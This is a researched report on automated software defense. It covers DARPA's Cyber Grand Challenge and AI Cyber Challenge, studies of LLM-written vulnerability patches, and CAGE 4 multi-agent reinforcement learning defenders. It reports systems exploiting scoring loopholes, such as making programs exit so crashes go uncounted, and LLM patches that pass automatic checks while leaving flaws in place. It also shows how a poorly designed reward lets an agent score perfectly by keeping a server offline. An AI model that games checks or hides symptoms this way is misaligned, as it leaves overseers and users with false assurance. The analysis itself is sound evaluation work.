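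Mayhem's last successful exploit came in round 49, and it was inactive for most of the last 30 rounds. Its team saw from the traffic data that it had stopped submitting anything and asked DARPA for permission to restart it. DARPA checked its own equipment, found no fault and refused, because the contest required full autonomy.

Nobody established the cause. Team members told Vamosi that Mayhem had probably received data faster than it could process it, so it was sending answers for rounds that were already over. A failing disk may have slowed it down. The team had never tested a run of that length, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that DARPA's practice sessions averaged about 30 minutes.

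The stall hardly affected the result. Mayhem was about 11,700 points ahead of the idle system after the first 30 rounds, less than a third of the game, and about 11,500 ahead at the end. After those rounds, it scored about as well as the idle system, both before and after it stalled.

Luckily, Mayhem's services kept running when it failed, whereas McAfee's faulty update took down the computers it was meant to protect. If Mayhem had stalled just after deploying a bad patch, nobody could have withdrawn the patch.

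### Tactics that the rules rewarded

A team that broke into one rival's service typically earned about 33 points, and the rival lost up to 100. The prizes were zero-sum even though the points were not, because prizes depended only on rank. Lowering a rival's score therefore helped a team nearly as much as raising its own.

Sending an attack carried no penalty, even if it had no chance of working. When Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crash anyway. Rebert hoped that rivals would mistake the crash for a real attack and lose about 200 points on a needless patch. Other teams sent meaningless attacks that could hide the real ones. One team's exploits kept the victim's processor busy after scoring, which could slow the victim's other services. Price and colleagues didn't measure whether this worked.

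Some teams used their patches to attack or mislead rivals. Mechanical Phish put a backdoor in each program it patched so that it could break into the copy if a rival copied the patch. The backdoor was designed to be extremely hard for other systems to use. Several teams did something similar, but no system deployed a rival's program that contained such a backdoor. Another team added a decoy flaw that was easy to find but impossible to reach during the contest, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

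To obstruct rivals' analysis, Mechanical Phish also added code to its patches that froze a common tool for running programs in a simulated environment. DARPA used the same tool for the live display, so the code unintentionally froze the display when DARPA tried to show an attack on one of these patches.

The qualifying round in 2015 had a different loophole. The 131 programs counted as vulnerable if they could crash. Team Shellphish later found that at least one team that qualified had made programs exit wherever it had discovered a crash. An exit didn't count as a crash, so the team earned points for defense, even though an attacker could still shut down the service at will. Team Shellphish's own tool applied the same idea more carefully, making a program exit only when it was about to crash.

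DARPA's attempt to encourage precise repairs also went wrong. DARPA penalized overhead partly to discourage generic hardening, which makes any flaw harder to exploit without fixing it. But it had padded each program with an unnecessary document and a calculation on it, to make the tiny programs less sensitive to small changes. Teams learned to remove the padding, which offset the overhead of generic hardening. Price and colleagues conclude that overhead penalties alone can't force teams to repair small programs precisely.

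Patching many programs wasn't enough in the qualifying round either. Trail of Bits reports in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its system found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, yet came ninth and missed the final. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues mention a team, probably this one, that was among those that found the most crashes but failed to qualify because its patches performed poorly.

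### What carries over to real networks

The idle system's success depended heavily on DARPA's scoring. A system lost 200 points for a round offline and 100 for a break-in, and break-ins left no lasting damage. For a hospital or a bank, stolen records could be far worse than five minutes of downtime. Team Shellphish counted 68 break-ins to Mechanical Phish's services and 259 to the idle system's. If everyone had played the same way, an extra penalty of 22 points per break-in would have put Mechanical Phish ahead.

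Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* calls the idle system's third place a coincidence of the teams' scores, and this narrow margin supports that view. The finding that needless patches are harmful is better supported, since the automated defenders that Nyberg and colleagues tested on a very different network also often did more harm than good.

The attackers were also weak. Every service had a flaw, yet the seven systems together exploited only a quarter of the services. Mayhem later played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and came last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555. Against stronger attackers, more flaws would be worth patching, so a defense that copied Mayhem's reluctance to patch without checking how capable its attackers were could do very badly.

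In other ways the contest was easier than defending a real network. Each service's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of tests of its correct behavior, and DARPA gave the systems feedback on their patches. Few administrators have such tests or feedback for their own software. Mechanical Phish still had to withdraw more than a fifth of its patches. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubt that their method of rewriting programs would work well on large, complex ones, and say it can't guarantee that a rewritten program still behaves correctly. DARPA's next contest, which *SoK* (2026) analyzes, used real open-source software.

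The contest's rivalry only partly carries over to real networks. Companies that run the same software usually gain when others patch it, so they have little reason to booby-trap a patch. Attackers, however, do gain when a defense harms itself. Useless crashes like Mayhem's are an easy way to provoke a defense system that reacts too readily, and they would work on a company's network for the same reason they might have worked in the contest.

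ForAllSecure later sold Mayhem to the US Department of Defense, mainly to find flaws. The company's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* reports that early users wanted flaw-finding most. Its market research suggested that fully autonomous patching was premature, for legal rather than technical reasons. If Mayhem rewrote a vendor's program, the customer might violate the license or lose the right to support, even if the patch worked.

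## Automatic repair of real software in the AI Cyber Challenge and since

In the 2016 contest, every patch went into a running service, and its owner soon lost points for a bad one. In DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems searched the source code of real open-source projects for flaws and submitted repairs, but nobody put the repaired programs into use. An idle system would have scored nothing. The results are therefore good evidence about whether a program can write a correct repair, but weak evidence about when it should install one.

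### The final of August 2025

DARPA held the contest with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenge projects, versions of real software such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

According to *SoK*, the 2026 study of the contest, the final contained 63 known flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them by hand so a language model couldn't have memorized the repairs.

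A patch earned up to six points. A proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, earned up to two. Systems could also score by judging whether reports from other tools were right, and by linking each patch to the matching proof. Late patches and proofs lost up to half their value. To discourage guessing, the organizers multiplied a system's points on each challenge by

$$1-(1-r)^4$$

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system lost practically nothing if nine in ten were accurate, and only about 6% if half were. This was lenient. A maintainer, the person who looks after an open-source project, would hardly consider a tool that is wrong half the time only 6% worse than a perfect one.

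### How the systems repair a flaw

All seven systems follow roughly the same loop. Suppose one of them has found a picture that crashes an image viewer. A sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, reports where the crash happened. The mistake may be elsewhere in the code, so some systems begin with root-cause analysis, in which a language model reads the code and tries to find the mistake. A model then writes a patch. The system builds the patched program, opens the picture again to check for a crash, and usually runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again. Before submitting a patch, four of the systems work out the smallest set of patches that covers all their proofs of vulnerability.

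Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, divides this loop among several agents. One diagnoses the cause, one retrieves relevant code, one writes the patch, and one studies failed attempts and suggests corrections. The company avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones would be enough once the problem was broken into small pieces.

FuzzingBrain, from a mostly academic team, has a much simpler design, in which a single agent writes patches without a separate diagnosis step. The system has 23 strategies, each a standalone script that gives the model different information. The team had AI write over 90% of the code. FuzzingBrain tests a draft patch against one proof and a finished patch against at most five, while Buttercup uses up to 15 proofs per sanitizer at both stages.

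The organizers counted 19 of Buttercup's 24 patches as accurate, but only 14 of FuzzingBrain's 60. Buttercup's multi-agent design may not explain the difference, because RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, also splits the work among agents, and only 20 of its 63 patches counted as accurate.

### What the percentages mean

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reported these results as 77% and 61% of 70 flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%.

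DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also states that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. This wording is mistaken, because the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 flaws but 80% of the 54 that the systems found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25% of all planted flaws.

These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a company that installed only one would get less. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19.

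The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them. *SoK* later reported 25, of which the systems patched 12.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost per competition task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defined the figure as the cost of one "task success", which could be a proof, a patch, a judgment on a report or a set of linked findings, so $152 did not necessarily cover both finding and fixing a flaw.

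The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. Buttercup cost $39,600 and produced 19 patches, or about $2,100 per patch.

The $152 figure is also hard to reconcile with the published results. At that price, $359,000 would have bought about 2,360 successes, but the counts in *SoK* add up to only about 430 accurate submissions, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicate proofs, which the contest's accuracy rules treated as neutral.

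None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems. Each finalist received $2 million to refine its system before the final, a total of $14 million, or 39 times what it cost to run them. That is mostly a one-time cost, since the teams agreed to release their systems as open source. The $152 also excludes the time a person needs to check each patch, which recurs with every repair.

### Systems that fell silent and one that couldn't stop

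Buttercup and RoboDuck competed well early in the final, but the organizers recorded no activity from Buttercup after the third of the seven phases or from RoboDuck after the fourth. Team Atlanta's Atlantis kept scoring to the end and won with 392.8 points, compared with Buttercup's 219.4 and RoboDuck's 210.7. A similar stall in 2016 had done Mayhem almost no harm, but in 2025 each new phase introduced flaws that an inactive system could not find or fix.

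Lacrosse, another finalist, failed in the opposite way when it generated over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. A few extra proofs help test a patch, but the thousandth adds almost nothing. Like Welchia's scanning, this activity grew out of proportion to the problem. A limit on proofs per flaw would probably have prevented the crash.

Other failures were more mundane:

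- BugBuster earned the second-most points for proofs, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches left it with very few points for repairs.
- Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a library for Office documents.
- Atlantis also allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark took up most of that time. It missed at least one repair there that one of its own agents could make under laboratory conditions.

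*SoK* concludes that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have ranked in the top three. Several of the paper's authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won with its system Atlantis, so they had some incentive to credit the victory to sound engineering. But the scores and activity records support that explanation, since most of Atlantis's lead came from phases in which its closest rivals had stopped.

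### A repair that breaks the program

A patch can pass every automatic check and still be semantically incorrect, meaning that it leaves the flaw in place or breaks the program's intended behavior. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) give an example from the programming language PHP in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*.

PHP's function `range` lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should return a list that counts down from 9.9, because PHP is supposed to convert the text `'0'` to a number. A faulty check of the endpoints' types sometimes made PHP treat a number as text. The call `range(9.9, [])`, which passes an empty list as the second endpoint, crashed PHP.

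PHP's developers corrected the faulty check. Another plausible patch, a more defensive one, adds a new check just before the crash and reports an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But with the defensive patch, `range(9.9, '0')` produces an error instead of a list of numbers. Any website that depends on such a call would break, and the automatic checks would not detect the problem. The test that the developers wrote for their repair caught it because it required the exact list.

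*SoK* measured how often this happens. It gave the contest's flaws to two simpler agents: Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a working proof and the sanitizer's report for each flaw. Two reviewers then examined every patch that passed the automatic checks.

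The study found 20 of Claude Code's 53 results (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%) semantically incorrect. It describes these as shares of patches, but they match its counts of flaws. A flaw counted as correctly patched if any of three runs produced a correct patch, so the error rate for individual patches could be higher. Newer models do better, so these figures are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

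Some patches stopped an endless loop by setting an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions, which hid the fault without fixing it. Others blocked one route to the flaw but missed the rest, or introduced a new bug such as a memory leak. In the image library libavif, one patch stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. Self-inflicted damage of this kind could go unnoticed for months, whereas people complain within minutes when a server is wrongly isolated.

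The manual review took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes for each of the 110 results, assuming 40-hour weeks. The contest systems also took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The organizers scored those patches mainly with proofs and functional tests, so some of the 43 successful repairs may also be semantically incorrect.

### Which checks went with higher accuracy

*SoK* associates higher patch accuracy with three practices: testing a patch against several proofs, fuzzing the program afterwards, and having a language model review the work. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them crash it. The study's data allow a closer comparison:

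| System | Accurate patches | Proofs tested before submission | Fuzzing after the patch | Model judges the patch | Also submits patches without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 of 11 (100%) | Up to 20 | 5 minutes | Yes | No |
| Atlantis | 31 of 37 (83.8%) | All | No | Yes | No |
| Buttercup | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | Up to 15 per sanitizer | No | No | No |
| BugBuster | 3 of 4 (75%) | All | No | No | No |
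| Lacrosse | 1 of 3 (33.3%) | One | No | No | Yes |
| RoboDuck | 20 of 63 (31.7%) | All | No | No | Yes |
| FuzzingBrain | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | Up to 5 | 25 seconds, if there is no proof | If there is no proof | Yes |

Artiphishell used all three practices and had a perfect record, but on only 11 patches. Buttercup had no final judge, though one of its agents reviewed failed attempts. RoboDuck tested its patches against every proof it had and still did badly.

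The last column separates the systems better than any of the three practices does. The four most accurate systems never submitted a patch without a proof, while the other three did. Those four also calculated the smallest set of patches they needed, which would have raised their accuracy directly because the organizers counted a redundant patch as inaccurate even if it worked. *SoK* attributes most of the errors by RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

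FuzzingBrain's 23.3% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of its repairs were wrong. Some of Artiphishell's repairs could also have been wrong despite its 100%, since a patch that failed the organizers' functional tests counted neither for nor against a system's accuracy. With only seven systems that differed in many ways, the contest can't show how much any single check helped.

### What stricter tests found in 2026

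*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about the value of each check. The researchers gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs, and moved old flaws into newer, altered code so that agents couldn't copy a repair from memory. This precaution was necessary because, on an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches had been nearly identical to the developers' own.

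The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks. Shen and colleagues then used fuzzing to find other inputs that trigger the same flaw, typically several dozen. Only 81.7% of the patches withstood all of them. Finally, they compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a version they had repaired themselves, and ran the project's tests. After these checks, 59.2% of tasks still counted as solved.

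Additional proofs exposed bad patches in about 15% of tasks, and the tests of normal behavior exposed them in another 22%. The output comparison needs a correct repair, which nobody has for a new flaw. A defense could instead compare the patched program's output with the original's, but a correct repair sometimes has to change the output.

A flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, shows why. The compiler packed some function calls incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The developers corrected the packing, so those calls worked. An agent only added a check where the program crashed. Similar calls could still crash the program, and some others silently produced wrong results.

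Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the correct fix is in a function that the crash report doesn't list, so agents would probably score higher than 59.2% on ordinary flaws.

The same tests compare simple and elaborate designs more fairly. Buttercup with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42.7% of tasks, while OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, solved 58.2% with the same model. Atlantis solved 48.4% with two leading models and a budget four times as large. Trail of Bits built Buttercup around weaker models, and its fixed division of labor may limit a stronger one. On these tasks, at least, teams of specialized agents showed no sign of repairing software better than a single capable agent.

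Le and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested models on 112 past flaws in 84 projects. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' own tests in only 60.7%. Models are improving on both measures, since Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older and smaller model, managed 77.7% and 43.8%. Some failures may be harmless, because developers' tests can enforce a project's conventions as well as correct behavior.

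If attackers are already using one particular input, a patch that blocks it can give defenders more time, even if it only hides the symptom, provided that nobody marks the flaw as fixed. Le and colleagues therefore go a little too far in arguing that such a patch is worse than none because it gives false assurance.

### The dispute over 1Password's results

The most pessimistic figures come from the password-manager company 1Password. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities from 2026, each of which needed changes in several places. noze's *Model-generated patches* gives the breakdown for 6,080 patches: 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behavior, and 53.9% failed or introduced a new vulnerability.

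Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarizes a review in which Trail of Bits criticized the method because some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches it considered blocked the exploit 1Password had supplied. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* acknowledges that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do.

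The 86% and the 26% are compatible because blocking one exploit is far easier than completely repairing a flaw without side effects. Both sides have some stake in the outcome. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on automated patching, and it was the previous employer of all three 1Password authors, according to Hussain (2026) in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. The 26% is best read as a result for difficult repairs under sometimes bad instructions, not for patching in general.

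flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile but useful critique, points out that the study has no human baseline. In the two projects where it was possible to check, the developers' first fix was also defective. Two cases are too few for an error rate. But Shen and colleagues also found that commits labelled as security fixes don't always remove the underlying flaw, so human repairs are an imperfect standard too.

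### Most repairs are still proposals

Automatic patching has improved quickly. Meta (2025) notes that an early Google system fixed 15% of the crashes in its test set. By 2026, the large AI companies had programs, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, to find and repair flaws in widely used software.

As part of Daybreak, OpenAI and Trail of Bits paired dozens of engineers with open-source maintainers and gave them models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week produced hundreds of bugs, 64 pull requests and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. A pull request is a proposed change that takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it, so the number of working repairs could be much lower than 64.

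Maintainers sometimes decline patches. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own fix, which had a flaw that let a visitor crash the server. Human review kept out a change the maintainers didn't want, but it didn't prevent a faulty repair.

Maintainers also have limited time. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools create more review work for projects that often lack reliable funding. Filtering can help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The maintainers would probably have stopped reading if every finding had gone straight to them.

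Microsoft Perception's repairs are likewise only proposals. Keeping a person in charge of the final step seems right while patches that stop a crash can still fail a stricter test, as more than a third of the best agent's did in *PatchBench*. The reviewer needs to know more than that all checks passed, because bad patches can pass them too. A list of inputs on which the old and new programs behave differently would be more useful, since a maintainer can often tell which behavior is correct.

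Review also takes time that defenders may not have. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects need to release repairs faster. Microsoft's vulnerability shielding gives people time to check the permanent repair. If the shield causes trouble, they can remove it without undoing a change to the program.

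## Coordination among learning defensive agents

Buttercup's engineers decided in advance which agent would diagnose a flaw and which would write the patch. Agents that learn by trial and error might find a better way to divide the work, perhaps one no engineer would have thought of. They might also learn to undo each other's work, which would be hard to spot because nobody wrote down the rules they follow.

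The best-known test is CAGE Challenge 4, a 2024 contest in which five agents defend a simulated network. TTCP, a defense research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US, ran it. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues designed it to test whether teams of learning agents can protect a large organization's network, as they write in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. The best team of learning agents finished fifth, behind four entries that followed hand-written rules.

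### How a team learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. Training makes an action more likely if high rewards tended to follow it. The aim is to maximize the total of future rewards,

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

where r is the reward at each later step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

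Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several such agents together, which creates two new problems. The agents in CAGE 4 share one reward, so if one takes a busy server offline, all five lose points and the reward doesn't show which agent was responsible. Each agent's environment also changes as the others learn. For example, an agent may learn to restore a server after every alarm, just before its neighbor starts blocking the attacks that caused the alarms.

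*Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li, 2023) compares two ways to train teams of defensive agents. In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. In centralized training, the training program uses information from the whole team, but each agent later acts only on its own observations.

### What each agent sees, does and communicates

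The network in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* belongs to a fictional military base that coordinates drone patrols. Four of the five defensive agents protect one zone each, and the fifth protects the three headquarters zones. Each zone has 3 to 10 user computers and 1 to 6 servers, varying from game to game. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that no agent defends, so the agents can never remove the attacker completely.

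An agent sees only its own part of the network. For each machine, it receives one bit that indicates a suspicious process and another that indicates a suspicious connection. It also sees which other zones are blocked, which ones should be, and what phase the base's mission is in. It can then take one of these actions:

| Action | Steps it takes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Reports suspicious processes and connections (the default action) |
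| Analyse | 2 | Examines the files on one machine |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that raises an alarm if the attacker touches it |
| Remove | 3 | Stops the processes that monitoring flagged |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a machine to a known good state, but interrupts its user's work |
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Changes the firewall between two zones |

The agents can send each other eight-bit messages, which have 256 possible values. TTCP did not assign meanings to these values, so a designer has to define a code or let the agents learn one.

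Every machine also has a simulated user, and about 1% of the users' actions cause a false alarm. The team starts with zero points and loses some whenever a user can't work, a user connects to a compromised service, or the attacker disrupts a service. Most of these events deduct between 1 and 5 points, but while a mission is active in an operational zone, the penalty for a user's failed work there is 10, the same as for a successful attack. The official CAGE Challenge tutorial *Agents* notes that most of the reward depends on how the defenders' choices affect users.

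### A reward that leaves out the users

A small example shows why that matters. One agent defends one server. At each step, the attacker has a 10% chance of taking over the server if it is running normally. The agent notices a takeover at the end of the step and can restore the server during the next one. Nobody can use or attack the server while it is being restored. The table gives approximate averages over 110 steps.

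| Policy | Steps compromised | Steps offline | Score if only compromise costs a point | Score if offline steps also cost a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always restore | 0 | 110 | 0 | −110 |
| Restore after each break-in | 10 | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| Never restore | 101 | 0 | −101 | −101 |

If the reward penalizes only compromise, a policy of constantly restoring the server gets a perfect score, even though nobody can use the server. If the reward also deducts a point for each step the server is offline, the same policy scores the worst of the three.

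The penalty doesn't need to be that large. Let p be the chance of a break-in at each step and c the cost of an offline step, with a compromised step costing 1. An agent that waits for break-ins has on average one compromised step and one offline step in every 1/p + 1 steps. Waiting is better than constant restoration if

$$1+c<c\left(\frac{1}{p}+1\right),\quad\text{that is,}\quad c>p$$

Any penalty above 0.1 is enough here, but if it exceeds about 9 points, the best of the three policies is to leave the attacker in place.

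An earlier CAGE challenge included a baseline that only ever restored machines. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), a learned agent clearly outscored it.

### Hand-written rules came first

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes KEEP, the best learned entry in CAGE 4. Its agents represent the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines, and apply the same calculation to every machine, so they can handle a zone of any size. King and colleagues report that the organizers blamed the other learned teams' poor results mainly on their inability to adapt to the changing network.

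The third- and fourth-place entries used one very simple rule in every zone. PUNCH Cyber's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* explains that each agent examined its machines in turn and restored the infected ones. A learning agent that the company trained with the same information about files would have placed eleventh.

After the contest, *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) introduced H-MARL, whose agents switch between learned policies for narrower tasks. Its best version would have placed third. A variant that also learned when to switch scored only −181.62.

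| Team | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Rules | −113.81 |
| Second place | Rules | −118.46 |
| H-MARL (after the contest) | Learned | −129.53 |
| PUNCH Cyber, third place | Rules | −142.72 |
| PUNCH Cyber, fourth place | Rules | −167.25 |
| KEEP, fifth place | Learned | −193.68 |
| PUNCH Cyber's learning agent | Learned | −1,113.1 |
| Doing nothing | None | −6,592.68 |

All the named teams did far better than doing nothing, unlike most systems in the 2016 contest. The differences between the good teams are harder to interpret.

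### What the score measures

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the benchmark by rerunning KEEP and H-MARL, usually for 100 games of 500 steps, and recording which actions the simulator actually carried out. Their average scores, −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL, were close to the published ones, but they found that the scores partly reflect factors other than defense quality.

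The team loses one point each time it orders a machine to be restored. The official reward tables don't list this penalty, but it makes up 41.4% of KEEP's losses and about 40 points of the 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL. A comment in the code describes it as a penalty for downtime. The team already loses points when users can't work on a machine that is being restored, so the score may count the same disruption twice.

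The simulator also discards any order that reaches an agent while it is busy. It reports no error, and it still deducts the penalty for a discarded Restore. The standard observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL have extra code that checks this, and switching it off lowered their scores by about 100 and 146 points per game, respectively. This flaw may partly explain why PUNCH Cyber's learning agent, which used an extended version of the standard observation, did badly. The company's rule-based agents counted steps, so they could wait until they were no longer busy.

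Luck also affects the scores. KEEP draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities, and these draws account for 88.9% of the variation in its results from game to game. An average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the leading teams' scores varied as much, the gap between first and second place would be too small to show which team was better. Retraining adds even more variation. After repairing some faults in KEEP's training program, Rice and colleagues trained it from scratch three times, and the resulting versions scored −317, −219 and −190.

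The audit also measured self-attack. Only 45.6% of the machines that KEEP restored were compromised, so about 42 of its 77 restorations per game were unnecessary. KEEP still did much better than chance, since only 18.9% of the machines it could choose from were compromised at any given time. H-MARL was more accurate, with 75.4% of its Restore and Remove actions combined targeting a compromised machine, compared with at most 33.3% of KEEP's.

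Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results and found that none gives enough detail to make its scores comparable. They also state, incorrectly, that no team ranked above KEEP released its code. PUNCH Cyber published the code for both of its rule-based entries, so others could audit those too.

### Simpler rewards

CAGE 4 uses a dense reward, which adds up many small penalties at every step. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether agents do better with a sparse reward, such as one point for every step in which no machine is compromised. They trained single agents, not teams, in two simulators. Yawning Titan was set up as a line of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE is a faster version of the 13-machine CAGE Challenge 2. For each setup they trained 25 agents and tested each in 1,000 games.

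The evaluation score was the number of compromised machines, chosen because it didn't depend on the reward used in training. Each step's score was the higher of two counts, one taken partway through the step and one at the end. With only the count at the end, an agent that restored a machine immediately after every break-in would seem to have prevented them all.

In Yawning Titan, the best sparse reward gave agents a point when no machine was compromised and subtracted one when all were. Agents with this reward averaged 2.0 compromised machines, compared with 6.2 for the most elaborate dense reward. A reward that only punished total compromise did worst, with an average of 10.3. As an agent improves, it triggers that punishment less often, so it has little left to learn from.

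The sparse reward's advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE, with 1.29 compromised machines compared with 1.41 under the standard dense reward, and the margins of error overlap. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse reward did worse, with 3.11 compromised machines compared with 2.02. This result conflicts with Bates and colleagues' own conclusion that sparse rewards lead to less risky policies. The attacker gained full control of important machines far less often under the sparse reward, but disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per game, compared with 0.03 under the dense reward.

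These sparse rewards don't account for disruption, so they could encourage constant restoration, and they probably do in the line of machines. The attacker always enters through the first machine. When the attacker moves first in each step, the best possible score is an average of 0.9 compromised machines, which an agent can achieve by restoring the first machine at every step. The study's score counts only compromised machines, so it doesn't measure the harm to users.

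In MiniCAGE, however, agents with sparse rewards restored machines less often than agents with the standard reward. A likely reason is that an agent can deal with only one machine at a time, so a needless restoration leaves the other twelve unattended. A team with one agent per machine would not have this constraint, so team rewards should probably penalize disruption explicitly.

### From one simulator to another, and to real networks

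A defender's score can drop sharply against a different attacker, even in the same simulator. When Rice and colleagues used an attacker that focused on disrupting services, KEEP scored −1,116 and H-MARL scored −843, about six times their usual losses.

A defender can also do worse against an easier attacker. King and colleagues modified the attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 to skip about half their turns, and one of that contest's two best entries then lost up to 1,982% more points. It had learned a separate policy for each of two attackers and chose the wrong one when the attacker was slow. King and colleagues' own agent did about as well as before or better. When they changed the order in which the simulator listed the machines, the scores of their flexible agents changed by less than 2%, but a version that relied on fixed positions did almost as badly as random actions. These results show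 that good design can make a defender more adaptable within one simulator. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* also reports that H-MARL's narrower policies could handle new attackers after some further training.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 25 specialists to divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualization gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modeling gap comes from how designers turn events on the network into observations, actions, rewards and time steps. For example, simulated attackers and defenders take turns, while real attackers don't. Bates and colleagues found that, with the best sparse reward, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 when the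 attacker always moved first to 4.5 when the order was random.

Evidence about moving a trained defender from one simulator to another is scarce. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) treats this as the same basic problem as moving to a real network, because in both cases the agent's observations and actions have to be matched to new ones. But it studies attacking agents, which, unlike defenders, don't have to keep services running.

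The best evidence about realistic networks still comes from an experiment by Nyberg and colleagues, who trained single agents in a simulator and then had them defend virtual machines. Against the faster attacker, those agents did more harm than good. Nyberg and colleagues point out that most other researchers test only in simulation. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) does too, and notes that there is little precedent for testing its agents on the emulated network. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) avoids the transfer from simulation by training an agent directly on an emulated network that runs real software, but its users and attackers are artificial.

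In 2024 Frazer-Nash Consultancy reported that British defense research had achieved automatic defense against a "real" attack on a "real" network (quotation marks in the original). Rice and colleagues know of no organization that protects its working network with a defender trained by reinforcement learning. Learned defenders may have weaknesses that an attacker can trigger deliberately, and tests against scripted attackers are unlikely to reveal them.

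### Would anyone recognize emergent coordination?

Emergent coordination is joint behavior that no designer specified and that depends on the agents' interaction. A good team score is weak evidence of it, because five agents might each defend their own zone well and ignore the rest. Three experiments would provide better evidence.

One way to test whether joint training helps is to train each agent separately, alongside partners that follow fixed rules, and then put the agents together. If they perform as well as a team that trained together, joint training did not improve performance.

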